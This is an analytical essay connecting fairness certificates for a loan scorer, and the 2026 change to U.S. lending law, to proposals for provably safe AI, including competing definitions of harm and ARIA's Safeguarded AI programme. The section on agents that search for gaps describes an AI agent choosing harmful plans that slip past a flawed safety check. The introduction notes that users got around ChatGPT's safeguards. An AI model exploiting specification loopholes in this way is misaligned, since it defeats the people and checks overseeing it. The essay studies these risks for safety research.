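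American law on disparate impact concerns neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group without a legitimate justification. People often reduce it to the employment regulator's guideline that one group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of another's. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) rejects this reduction. Selbst and colleagues explain that the guideline is only a first step. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and the worker can reply that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative. This last step compares the model with other models, so no property of the model alone can settle it.

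In consumer lending, this law changed in 2026. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had referred to an "effects test" since the 1970s. Its official commentary noted that people could use the test to challenge neutral factors in credit scoring. The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), removed the test, and its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the Act doesn't authorise disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a guide by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.

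Suppose that early in 2026, with the effects test in mind, a lender cut the scorer's postcode coefficient from 0.3 to 0.05 and then obtained a certificate under the metric that gives postcode zero weight. The largest gap is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, so the scorer passes at δ = 0.1. The certificate was relevant evidence that postcodes had little effect, but it did not prove compliance, because incomes could still differ between groups. On 21 July the proof was still valid, but the effects test was no longer in Regulation B. The same certificate keeps more of its legal relevance for a mortgage, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims.

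The attribute-flip test still doesn't capture everything Regulation B requires, because intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral factor as a proxy. Two lenders could use the same postcode-based formula, one because postcodes predict default and the other to keep out an ethnic group. Both would pass the test, but only the second would clearly be breaking the law. Selbst and colleagues make this point about employment, where firing someone because of race is illegal but firing the same person for another reason may be legal. The corrected scorer from the causal example is counterfactually fair under the direct-effect model, but it uses the protected attribute, which a court would probably see as treating applicants differently by race.

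The same rule also changed Regulation B's ban on lenders discouraging prospective applicants on grounds such as race. According to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the ban now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate. Rouzer (2026), writing for the National Consumer Law Center in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, says the ban previously stopped lenders from choosing not to open branches or advertise in Black communities. A certificate for the scorer can't replace that protection, because it doesn't cover people who never apply.

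The legal position could change again, which is one reason to give certificates review dates. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). But a lawsuit in the District of Columbia seeks to strike down the new Regulation B, and on 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another challenge. If either restores the effects test, the lender's certificate will become relevant to Regulation B again, with no change to the model or the proof.

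## Specifications of safety and harm in proposals for provably safe AI

Some researchers propose that developers of powerful AI systems should have to show, with a proof or a sound numerical bound, that a system's actions will not cause unacceptable harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, group these proposals under the name guaranteed safe AI. They think testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a system's safety. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day.

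A proof about harm needs a definition of harm. People also disagree about how to define harm, and the choice of definition can change the result as much as the choice of similarity metric did for the loan scorer.

### The parts of a safety guarantee

In guaranteed safe AI, a world model describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, with an outright proof or by bounding the probability of a violation.

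A specification ψ takes the system's policy π (its rule for choosing actions) and a world model m, and returns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or bounds this number, and the guarantee holds if the result lies in a permitted range.

One of the paper's examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its world model relates molecular structures to disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin. The verifier checks whether the risk from each sequence is below a set bound.

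| Guaranteed safe AI | Counterpart in a fairness certificate |
|---|---|
| World model | The input domain and, for counterfactual fairness, the causal model |
| Safety specification | The similarity metric and ε |
| Permitted range | δ |
| Verifier | The solver that bounds the largest gap in scores |

The verifiers used to certify fairness closely match those in proposals for provably safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). A sound bound is at level 9, so the method that Benussi and colleagues use to certify neural networks would qualify for that level.

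The world model has a less exact counterpart in fairness certification. The loan scorer's certificate concerns only the scorer's inputs and outputs, so it needs no description of the world beyond the range of possible applicants. Safety usually concerns outcomes, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can verify a statement about outcomes without a world model. Counterfactual fairness is closer to safety in this respect, because someone has to specify how race affects postcodes before verification can start. A guarantee that covers the loan officer as well as the scorer is also closer, because it needs an assumption about how often she reverses refusals.

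The paper's definition also says that the specification should encode society's criteria for risk, "which should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". Because of the word "ideally", a system could meet the definition even if its developer had chosen the criteria alone. Dwork and colleagues likewise hoped that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would supply similarity metrics. Both papers value openness because outsiders can challenge an assumption once someone has written it down.

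### Levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Most levels in this ranking have a rough equivalent in fairness.

| Level | Safety specification | Rough equivalent in fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A model that nobody has checked |
| 1 | Human judges assess the system by intuition | A panel says whether decisions look fair |
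| 2 | A rule in ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets | Telling a chatbot to treat similar applicants similarly |
| 3 | A handwritten formal rule for a limited property | The attribute-flip test |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks stand for human concepts | A threshold on a learned embedding |
| 5 | A formula built from parts that an AI writes and people audit | A metric that an AI drafts and a panel checks weight by weight |
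| 6 | A handwritten formal rule for a comprehensive property | A full metric for lending |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context | None |

Specifications at higher levels are not easier to agree on. A level 3 rule may be easy to accept because it covers so little, whereas a level 7 specification would have to settle every moral dispute, including the one about postcodes. A complete encoding can record the wishes of two people who want opposite things, but it still needs a rule for choosing between them.

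The paper gives the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. The word "harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. More knowledge of the world would help predict the effects of advice but might not help settle these disagreements.

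Learning the specification from people's behaviour raises problems that learned metrics also have. Dalrymple and colleagues report that most sources of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit several different accounts of what people want. The learned specification is also usually hard to interpret.

Another option is a rulebook, which the paper suggests for self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of formal rules with a ranking that determines which rule gives way when two conflict. The ranking can be partial, so the people writing a rulebook don't have to compare every pair of values on one scale. But if a car has to break one of two rules that aren't ranked against each other, the rulebook doesn't determine which.

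### Harm as a shortfall from a default

For a formal definition of harm, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with one by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. Halpern is an author of both papers. The definition takes a structural causal model and adds a utility u between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a default utility d, which represents how well off the person should normally be. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

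1. The actual outcome is worse than the default, so u(actual) < d.
2. Taking this action instead of some alternative caused the actual outcome instead of a better one.

Suppose a customer considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The waiter would have been better off with the tip, so the second condition holds. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, it is natural to set d at the waiter's utility with a tip, so the customer has harmed him. In a country where nobody expects a tip, d is the waiter's utility without one, so the first condition fails and there is no harm. The actions, causes and utilities are the same in both countries.

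Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing d. They accept that reasonable people will choose differently and count this as a feature of the definition. For example, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life can express their dispute as a disagreement about the default.

The second condition uses a definition of causation that allows some facts to be held fixed when considering what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a man dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have died even without the heart attack, so simply comparing the two outcomes shows no harm. But if we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

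This matters in their example of a self-driving car that detects a stationary vehicle it will hit in 8 seconds. The driver, Bob, may need 10 seconds to take control, so the car steers into a safety fence without alerting him, and he is injured. Being uninjured has utility 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the vehicle 0.

The car harmed Bob if d = 1 but not if d = 0.5. Beckers and colleagues call harm strict only if the alternative would not have turned out worse. Taking d = 1, the manufacturer considers only two options, steering into the fence and doing nothing. Bob would have had a worse injury if the car had done nothing, so the manufacturer can say that the harm was not strict and that the car was right to cause it. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both obstacles. If the causal model includes that option and he is right about his driving,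 the harm was strict.

Beckers and colleagues say their analysis is meant to locate this disagreement, not resolve it. A proof that a car almost never strictly harms its driver would therefore depend on who listed the car's options.

### Two treatments with equal recovery rates

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead of a default utility. They compare how well off a person is after action a with how well off the same person would have been after the default action ā, and count only the losses:

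harm = E[max(0, U(ā) − U(a))].

Here U(a) and U(ā) are the person's utilities after the two actions, and E is the average over everything that is uncertain.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. A mild treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A risky treatment cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive.

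Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the mild treatment, and their definition of harm accounts for this preference. Suppose survival has utility 1, death has utility 0, and the default is no treatment. The mild treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it, so its harm is 0. The risky treatment kills 20 per cent of patients, and half of those would have recovered untreated, so its harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

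The two treatments score the same under a specification that counts only deaths. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on actions and outcomes, there is some change in the environment after which a system that maximises it may do needless harm. They conclude that a system can avoid harm reliably only if it can reason about what would have happened otherwise.

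That reasoning needs a causal model, and trial data can't fully determine one. A trial of either treatment would show that 50 per cent of untreated patients and 80 per cent of treated patients survive. These figures are compatible with any harm between 0 and 0.2. Even if autopsies proved that the risky treatment had killed all the patients who died after taking it, nobody could observe how many of them would have lived without it. The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that the treatment is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who would not. The same problem arose with the two causal models of postcodes, which fitted the same records but led to opposite verdicts on the loan scorer.

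The calculated harm depends on the default as well as the model. Suppose the mild treatment is standard care and becomes the default, and that the two treatments work independently. Of the patients whom the risky treatment kills, 80 per cent would have survived on the mild one, so the risky treatment's harm rises to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the risky treatment is the default, its harm is 0 and the mild treatment's is 0.16.

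In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) get different figures again because they consider all the alternatives at once. They find that the mild treatment harms 16 per cent of patients, the share who die on it but would have lived on the risky one. The risky treatment harms 20 per cent, which is everyone it kills, including patients who would have died anyway, like the man whose heart attack came just before the cannonball.

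Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, prefer to define a new treatment as harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of standard care. This definition does not require imagining two outcomes for the same patient. Under it, neither treatment is harmful compared with no treatment, and the two are equally good.

Suppose a regulator will approve a prescribing system only if there is a proof that the treatment it recommends harms at most 5 per cent of patients.

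| Definition and baseline | Mild treatment | Risky treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, default of no treatment | 0%, pass | 10%, fail |
| Richens and colleagues, default of the mild treatment | 0%, pass | 16%, fail |
| Richens and colleagues, default of the risky treatment | 16%, fail | 0%, pass |
| Beckers and colleagues, all alternatives | 16%, fail | 20%, fail |
| Sawant and Stensrud, compared with no treatment | No harm, pass | No harm, pass |

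Every combination of verdicts appears in the table, although each row describes the same two treatments and the same patients.

### Choosing the baseline

Richens and colleagues do not offer a rule for choosing the default either. They say it is part of the question, like the choice of comparison treatment in a drug trial. If a doctor neglects a duty to prescribe the mild treatment and the patient dies, the natural default is the mild treatment, and the doctor probably did harm. If a passer-by with no duty of care does nothing, the natural default is no treatment, and he did no harm. Applying the formula therefore requires knowing what the doctor and the passer-by owed the patient.

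The default action never does harm by this definition. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a terrible allergic reaction has clearly harmed the patient, although by accident. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula assigns no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the natural comparison in such a case is with no treatment.

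If the default is to do nothing, a system that does nothing always passes. In the medical example, it would let half the patients die and still satisfy the regulator, much as a bank that refuses everybody is individually fair. If the default is the mild treatment, the harm of doing nothing is 0.3, because that treatment would have saved 30 per cent of all patients.

A default utility also leads to odd results. Richens and colleagues describe an officer who decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, whom an enemy marksman then shoots. If the officer had tried to help, a different marksman would have shot the soldier, so the soldier would have died either way. Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, the officer still harmed him, because one can hold fixed the fact that the other marksman didn't fire, in which case the rescue would have worked. Richens and colleagues think the officer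 only failed to benefit the soldier.

A baseline that moves over time creates another problem. Sawant and Stensrud illustrate it with tuberculosis, ranking six outcomes from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6).

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

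At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds would do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A regulator might compare each new drug with the current standard and approve it if it helped at least as many patients as it harmed. That regulator could approve strong antibiotics and then weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than with no treatment.

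The circle arises because this rule counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses. Richens and colleagues weigh losses by utility and prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility. A regulator that compared weighted benefits with weighted harms would avoid the circle, but it would need to choose the utilities. If it used the scale from 1 to 6, all three options would tie at an average of 3.5, but if only death mattered, leaving patients untreated would be the worst option.

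Richens and colleagues also let a decision-maker give harm extra weight by multiplying it by a number λ and subtracting the result from utility. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, the best daily dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams as λ rises from 0 to 100. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduces expected harm by 90 per cent and the drug's effect by only 2 per cent, so many people would accept some extra weight on harm, but the data don't determine how much.

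Adding up harm across people again raises the question of fairness. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. One harms people at random, and the other harms only poor African-Americans. The total is the same, so a specification that limits total harm treats them alike. A specification that also limited differences in risk between people would need to define who should face similar risks.

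### Objections to provable safety

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can build the world models these proofs need. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, such as the state of a patient's body, which would be very hard to get. Dickson adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades, and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification have mostly dismissed them.

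Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90 per cent over 100 steps and 37 per cent over 1,000. The reply is sound, but a long-running system would need an extremely accurate model for the guarantee to be useful. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, presumably with the kind of evidence that Dickson thinks is scarce.

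They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, in which case accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because a system that plans one attack needs to understand only what that attack involves, whereas a safety proof has to cover every harmful thing the system might do.

Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. Similarly, they say that most other approaches also need a formal statement of what the system should aim for. For example, a developer who trains a chatbot on human ratings has in effect chosen a specification, though nobody can read it. This is a good answer to someone who prefers another method because it seems to avoid the problem. But it doesn't show that anyone can solve the problem, and people may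 rely on a bad specification that comes with a formal guarantee more than they would rely on a chatbot's training.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, worries about this kind of overconfidence. He likes formal verification and wants it used as one approach among several, but he thinks many papers claim far more than they show. His disagreement with Dalrymple and colleagues may be smaller than the title suggests, because they also recommend a range of methods, including ordinary tests.

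Other critics argue that the limits are matters of principle. Young says in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified versions of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. That is a serious obstacle to a general method, but it doesn't rule out proofs in particular cases. For example, finding the largest gap in a ReLU network is also hard in the worst case, but solvers can do it for small networks.

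Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour once the behaviour is complex enough. The complexity of a record of behaviour is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The theorem shows that beyond some level, a verifier can't prove that a record is both safe and that complex. But certification only requires a proof that the record is safe. If the rule is that a car must stay below 50 kilometres an hour, a verifier can check the speeds in a record, however complex random sensor noise makes it. The theorem therefore does not support the broader claim. Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof to each decision, which is compatible with guaranteed safe AI.

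Supporters also point to properties that are easy to state. Dalrymple and colleagues list computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted area. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, a co-author of Dalrymple's, describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned it into readable code, and a verifier then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly.

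Tegmark calls this a toy example but thinks it makes it easier to defend the policy he wants, which is for governments to ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as they ban the sale of drugs without them. The comparison with drugs is useful, but it also shows how much harder it is to specify safety than addition. Everyone agrees on what it means to add correctly, whereas a drug regulator has to decide which side effects matter, how many are acceptable and what to compare the drug with. A regulator of general AI would face similar questions about almost everything people do.

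### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice that the researchers describe. Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in settings such as power grids. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

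The programme changed direction in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, because he thought ordinary models would soon have many of the same abilities. ARIA stopped selecting that team shortly before applications closed and moved £18 million towards tools for writing and checking proofs.

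ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme later dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects now share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Nora Ammann, also an author of the 2024 paper, has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he remains an adviser.

ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because the problem is urgent and feedback comes quickly. The choice also suits the method, because people rarely disagree about whether an attacker should be able to take over a water system. They are more likely to disagree about a specification for balancing a power grid, which may have to determine whose electricity is cut off first.

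In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, Ammann writes that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people will need to understand and audit those parts most carefully. She wants tools that help them by pointing out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, much as IronSpec showed programmers behaviour that their specifications allowed.

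Such tools can reveal mistakes but can't settle disagreements, so the thesis has a separate strand of work on eliciting and combining preferences. Ammann acknowledges that specifications involve choices about acceptable risk and about trade-offs between people's preferences. She wants methods that let the people affected deliberate about those choices, and mathematical bargaining rules that combine their views even when information about them is incomplete. The aim is specifications close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection.

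This goes further than the 2024 paper, which called collective deliberation ideal but proposed no process for it. The thesis doesn't yet choose a method. It also gives the example of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". That is a reasonable baseline for a new power-grid controller if the old one keeps running. For a system that allocates scarce medical care, the choice of baseline would be one of the first things for the public to discuss.

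### Agents that search for gaps

Lessons from fairness don't apply directly to AI safety, mainly because a capable agent may look for ways around a flawed specification, while a loan scorer with a flawed specification just applies the same formula to everyone.

Dalrymple and colleagues explain the danger with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. A specification often has to replace a complicated concept such as harm with something easier to measure. The measure may match the concept in normal situations but stop matching it when a system searches hard for actions that score well.

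Suppose one in every 1,000 possible plans is harmful but passes the safety check. A system whose choices are unrelated to gaps in the check will cause harm about 0.1 per cent of the time. Another system compares 10,000 plans that pass and picks the one that best achieves its goal. About ten of those plans are harmful, and if they work best because they take shortcuts that the check doesn't detect, the system will nearly always choose one of them.

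This danger remains even with a proof. The proof ensures that every plan satisfies the written rule in the modelled world, so a capable system can gain only from what the rule or the model leaves out. The (1 − ε)ⁿ calculation has the same weakness, because an ε estimated from ordinary operation may be far too low for a system that does best where the model is wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing the measure further. That helps if the specification is the system's only goal, but a system with another goal may still look for plans that barely pass. They also suggest monitors that hand control to a simpler backup if observations contradict the world model. Monitors can catch errors in the model, but if the specification overlooks some kind of harm, that harm can occur exactly as the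 model predicts and raise no alarm. ARIA notes that it is much harder for an AI to cheat a proof checker that demands a proof for all cases than to cheat a set of tests. Such a checker protects the step from specification to proof but does not improve the specification itself.

Fairness specifications can have loopholes too. Training can fit a network closely to one metric and leave large gaps under another. A lender can also apply the contractions that Räz describes, which lower one group's scores more than another's without breaking the rule. But a person has to find the lender's loophole, and the model stays the same until someone changes it. An agent could keep finding new loopholes faster than any panel could revise the specification.

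### Safety properties that few people dispute

Some safety properties are less contested than fairness. Almost everyone agrees that a DNA synthesiser should not make smallpox for an anonymous customer, or that a stranger should not be able to log in to a dam's control system. The main difficulty with such properties is technical. Their specifications can still contain mistakes, like the photo-sharing check that could never fail, but people will usually recognise a mistake when they see it. Such agreement is rarer for fairness in lending, because nearly every useful metric requires a contested judgement about how to treat features such as postcode.

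People are less likely to agree on a specification as it covers more. A short list of banned pathogens is easy to defend. The version of the DNA screener described earlier must reject any sequence that could be used to harm human health and accept sequences that help people flourish. Many sequences fit both descriptions, since vaccine researchers study dangerous viruses, so the limit on risk determines which research can go ahead. The paper's most ambitious example is a system that designs ways to stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. Countries could agree on every prediction in its world model and still want different temperatures.

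People who disagree about tips, treatments and postcodes can agree on many disasters that an AI system should not cause, such as the deaths of millions of people. They need no precise default to do so, because these outcomes are worse than any baseline they would propose. The choice of baseline matters more for everyday decisions, where one option leaves some people better off and others worse off. Even for a disaster, though, the specification needs a limit on its probability. The same system could meet a limit of one in a million per year but fail a limit of one in a billion, and people who agree about the disaster may disagree about how much benefit to give up for the lower risk.

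## Guarantees that allow for disagreement about the specification

A proof can be useful to both of the officials who disagree about postcodes if the lender changes what it proves. For example, the lender can certify the scorer under both officials' metrics, or only for the pairs of applicants that both officials consider similar. Each approach has a drawback, usually lower accuracy or a weaker guarantee.

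### Passing under every metric in a set

If a scorer passes under both officials' metrics, neither official has to give up their view. Suppose the lender uses f = 0.2 + b·income + c·postcode index and can still choose b and c. With ε and δ at 0.1, each view about which features matter limits b and c.

| View | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Income and postcode both matter | 0.1b + 0.1c ≤ 0.1 |
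| Postcode is irrelevant | 0.1b + c ≤ 0.1 |
| Income is irrelevant | b + 0.1c ≤ 0.1 |
| Both are irrelevant | b + c ≤ 0.1 |

The original scorer has b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. The lender must cut c to 0.05 to satisfy the official who thinks postcode is irrelevant. If postcodes predict default as well as the other official believes, the lender will then make more bad loans.

Someone who thinks both features are irrelevant requires b and c to total at most 0.1. All scores then lie within 0.1 of each other, so the scorer hardly distinguishes between applicants. The result is nearly as bad if one person rejects postcode and another rejects income. Changing one applicant's postcode to match another's can move the score by at most 0.1, and then changing the income to match can move it by at most another 0.1. So no scorer that satisfies both people, however complicated, can put two applicants more than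 0.2 apart.

A set of infinitely many metrics can still be easy to check. A scorer that passes with zero weight on postcode also passes with any higher weight, so the lender needs to check only the strictest metric, if there is one. The person who wants to ignore the most features therefore decides the outcome for everyone.

Dwork and colleagues imagined letting people choose from a "menu of metrics", each protecting some attributes. This would give applicants a say, but every comparison involves two applicants, who may choose different metrics. If the lender always used the metric that put the two closer together, one applicant's choice would limit the scores the lender could give others.

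### Several causal models at once

*When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) looks for predictors that are counterfactually fair under several causal models. Requiring a person's actual and counterfactual predictions to be exactly equal soon becomes too strict, because each new model adds constraints, and in the limit only a constant classifier satisfies them all. The paper therefore allows the two predictions to differ slightly.

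In the loan example, changing a from 0 to 1 raises the score by 0.12 under the direct-effect model and doesn't change it under the common-cause model. If the lender deducts k from the score of everyone with a = 1, changing a moves the score by |0.12 − k| under the first model and by k under the second. These can't both be zero, so exact fairness under both models would require the lender to drop postcode. With a tolerance of 0.1, any deduction from 0.02 to 0.1 works under both.

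A deduction of 0.09 even works for every model in which changing a raises the postcode index by between 0 and 0.6 and doesn't affect income, because the score never changes by more than 0.09. But if changing a could also raise income by 0.1, the score could change by 0.14 and the scorer would fail. The deduction also uses the protected attribute, so it may be illegal.

Russell and colleagues train a predictor to minimize its prediction error plus a penalty for each causal model. Each penalty is the average amount by which the gap between actual and counterfactual predictions exceeds the tolerance. They give the penalties just enough weight to meet the fairness limit.

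They tried this on the law school data with both causal models that Kusner and colleagues had used, and predictions got steadily less accurate as the tolerance shrank. On the COMPAS data, they used two causal models that differ in a few arrows. Even with a small tolerance, a logistic regression and a small neural network both clearly beat a constant classifier, and they approached the accuracy of unconstrained classifiers as the tolerance grew.

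These results are not certificates, because Russell and colleagues required the limit to hold for only 95 per cent of the people in each dataset. The limit also allowed a person's gap to exceed the tolerance with some probability, up to one half in the loosest setting.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that the method still needs a finite list of candidate models and asked where the list would come from. This is a serious problem because ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, as Valério and colleagues note. Nobody can examine them all, so someone has to decide which ones are plausible.

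### Weights on rival specifications

A lender that can't satisfy every specification could instead estimate its chance of satisfying the right one. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.7 to the metric with full weight on postcode and 0.3 to the metric with none. The original scorer passes only under the first, so it has a 0.7 chance of meeting the right specification.

Averaging the two postcode weights would hide the remaining risk. The scorer passes with a gap of about 0.093 under a metric with the average weight of 0.7, even though its gap is 0.35 if postcode is irrelevant. Russell and colleagues reject averaging over causal models for a similar reason. The averaged prediction can be very unfair under some or all of the models, and a regulator may want a limit on the worst case.

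*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious rule for AI systems that choose actions. The system considers many theories, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Each theory starts with a prior probability. As data arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well and lowers that of the others, giving the posterior.

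The rule ranks the theories by their posteriors. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then takes the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories gives, and rejects the action if that probability is above a set limit.

| Theory | Posterior | Share of the running total | Probability of harm |
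|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 3% |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 20% |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 90% |

With α = 0.05, the rule keeps A, B and C, so its estimate of harm is 20 per cent. The weighted average over all four theories is 4.9 per cent. If the limit is 5 per cent, a system that used the average would take the action, but the cautious rule rejects it.

Let p be the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody can identify, and let η be the chance of failure that people will accept. If α is less than ηp, then with probability at least 1 − η, the true probability of harm never exceeds the rule's estimate, however long the system runs.

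The proof starts from the fact that, when the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior doesn't rise on average. The chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/η is therefore at most η. If it never grows that much, the true theory's posterior stays above ηp, which is more than α, so the rule always keeps the true theory. The estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory kept, so it is at least as high as the probability under the true theory.

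Higher confidence requires a more cautious estimate. If each of the four theories had a prior of 0.25, α = 0.05 would give slightly less than 80 per cent confidence. Reaching 99 per cent would require α below 0.0025, and the rule would then also keep theory D, raising the estimate to 90 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which exploded if a reward was too high. When α was close to 0, the rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. A co-author describes the paper as basically maths and toy experiments in a post of the same name on the Alignment Forum. The paper assumes that a system can already calculate the posteriors, which is very hard for realistic theories.

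The theories can differ about how to interpret a safety specification as well as about facts, so in principle they could include both officials' metrics. But the guarantee requires one of the theories to be true. If moral claims can be true or false, a weight of 0.3 could express someone's confidence that postcode is irrelevant. If they can't, the weight could instead be the share of citizens who hold that view. A lender could usefully survey citizens and report that 70 per cent accept its metric, but the theorem wouldn't apply to that figure.

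Data on loans can't settle the weights either. The two officials may predict exactly the same defaults, and then Bayes' rule never changes the ratio between the weights on their views. Bengio and colleagues find the same problem with two theories, one that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, the ratio between the weights on the two theories doesn't change.

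*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, a 2026 paper on advising people how to change a decision about them, describes fairness research that weights each causal graph by how well it fits the data. This can rule out graphs that fit badly, but the direct-effect and common-cause models fit the loan records equally well, so their relative weights would depend on their initial weights.

Whoever sets the starting weights therefore has a lot of power, though less under the cautious rule than under an average. With α = 0.05, a view with a weight of 0.1 limits the system as much as one with a weight of 0.3. But a group with an extreme view can block almost anything if its view has just enough weight to stay on the list.

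### Properties that every side accepts

The lender could also certify only the requirements that everybody accepts. Both officials agree that two applicants are similar if their incomes and postcode indices each differ by at most 0.1. The original scorer's largest gap between such applicants is 0.08, so it qualifies for a certificate that neither official disputes. The official who sees postcode as a proxy would call this property necessary for fairness but not sufficient.

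The property gets weaker as more people have to agree on it. If a third official insists that job history matters, the certificate can cover only pairs that also have similar job histories. At the extreme, people might agree only on the attribute-flip test, which a model always passes if it never receives the attribute. But a violation of a weaker property is more convincing, because every side agrees that the model has treated someone unfairly.

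One can also weaken a property by replacing a limit for each person with a limit on averages, as Kim and colleagues do for sets of pairs. The causal equivalent is interventional fairness, which requires the distribution of predictions to stay the same when one sets the protected attribute to different values for the whole population. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) trains predictors for this property using a partly known causal graph whose nodes are clusters of variables. People therefore have to agree on less than they would with a complete graph.

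Some disagreements don't affect a guarantee about averages. For example, of the two postcode equations that fitted the same experimental results, one moves every score by 0.12 and the other moves scores by between 0.06 and 0.18. The average change is 0.12 under both, so people who disagree about which equation is right can still agree that the scorer meets a limit of 0.15 on average. But if the second equation is right, some applicants' scores change by more than 0.15, which the average doesn't show.

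### Voting on who is similar

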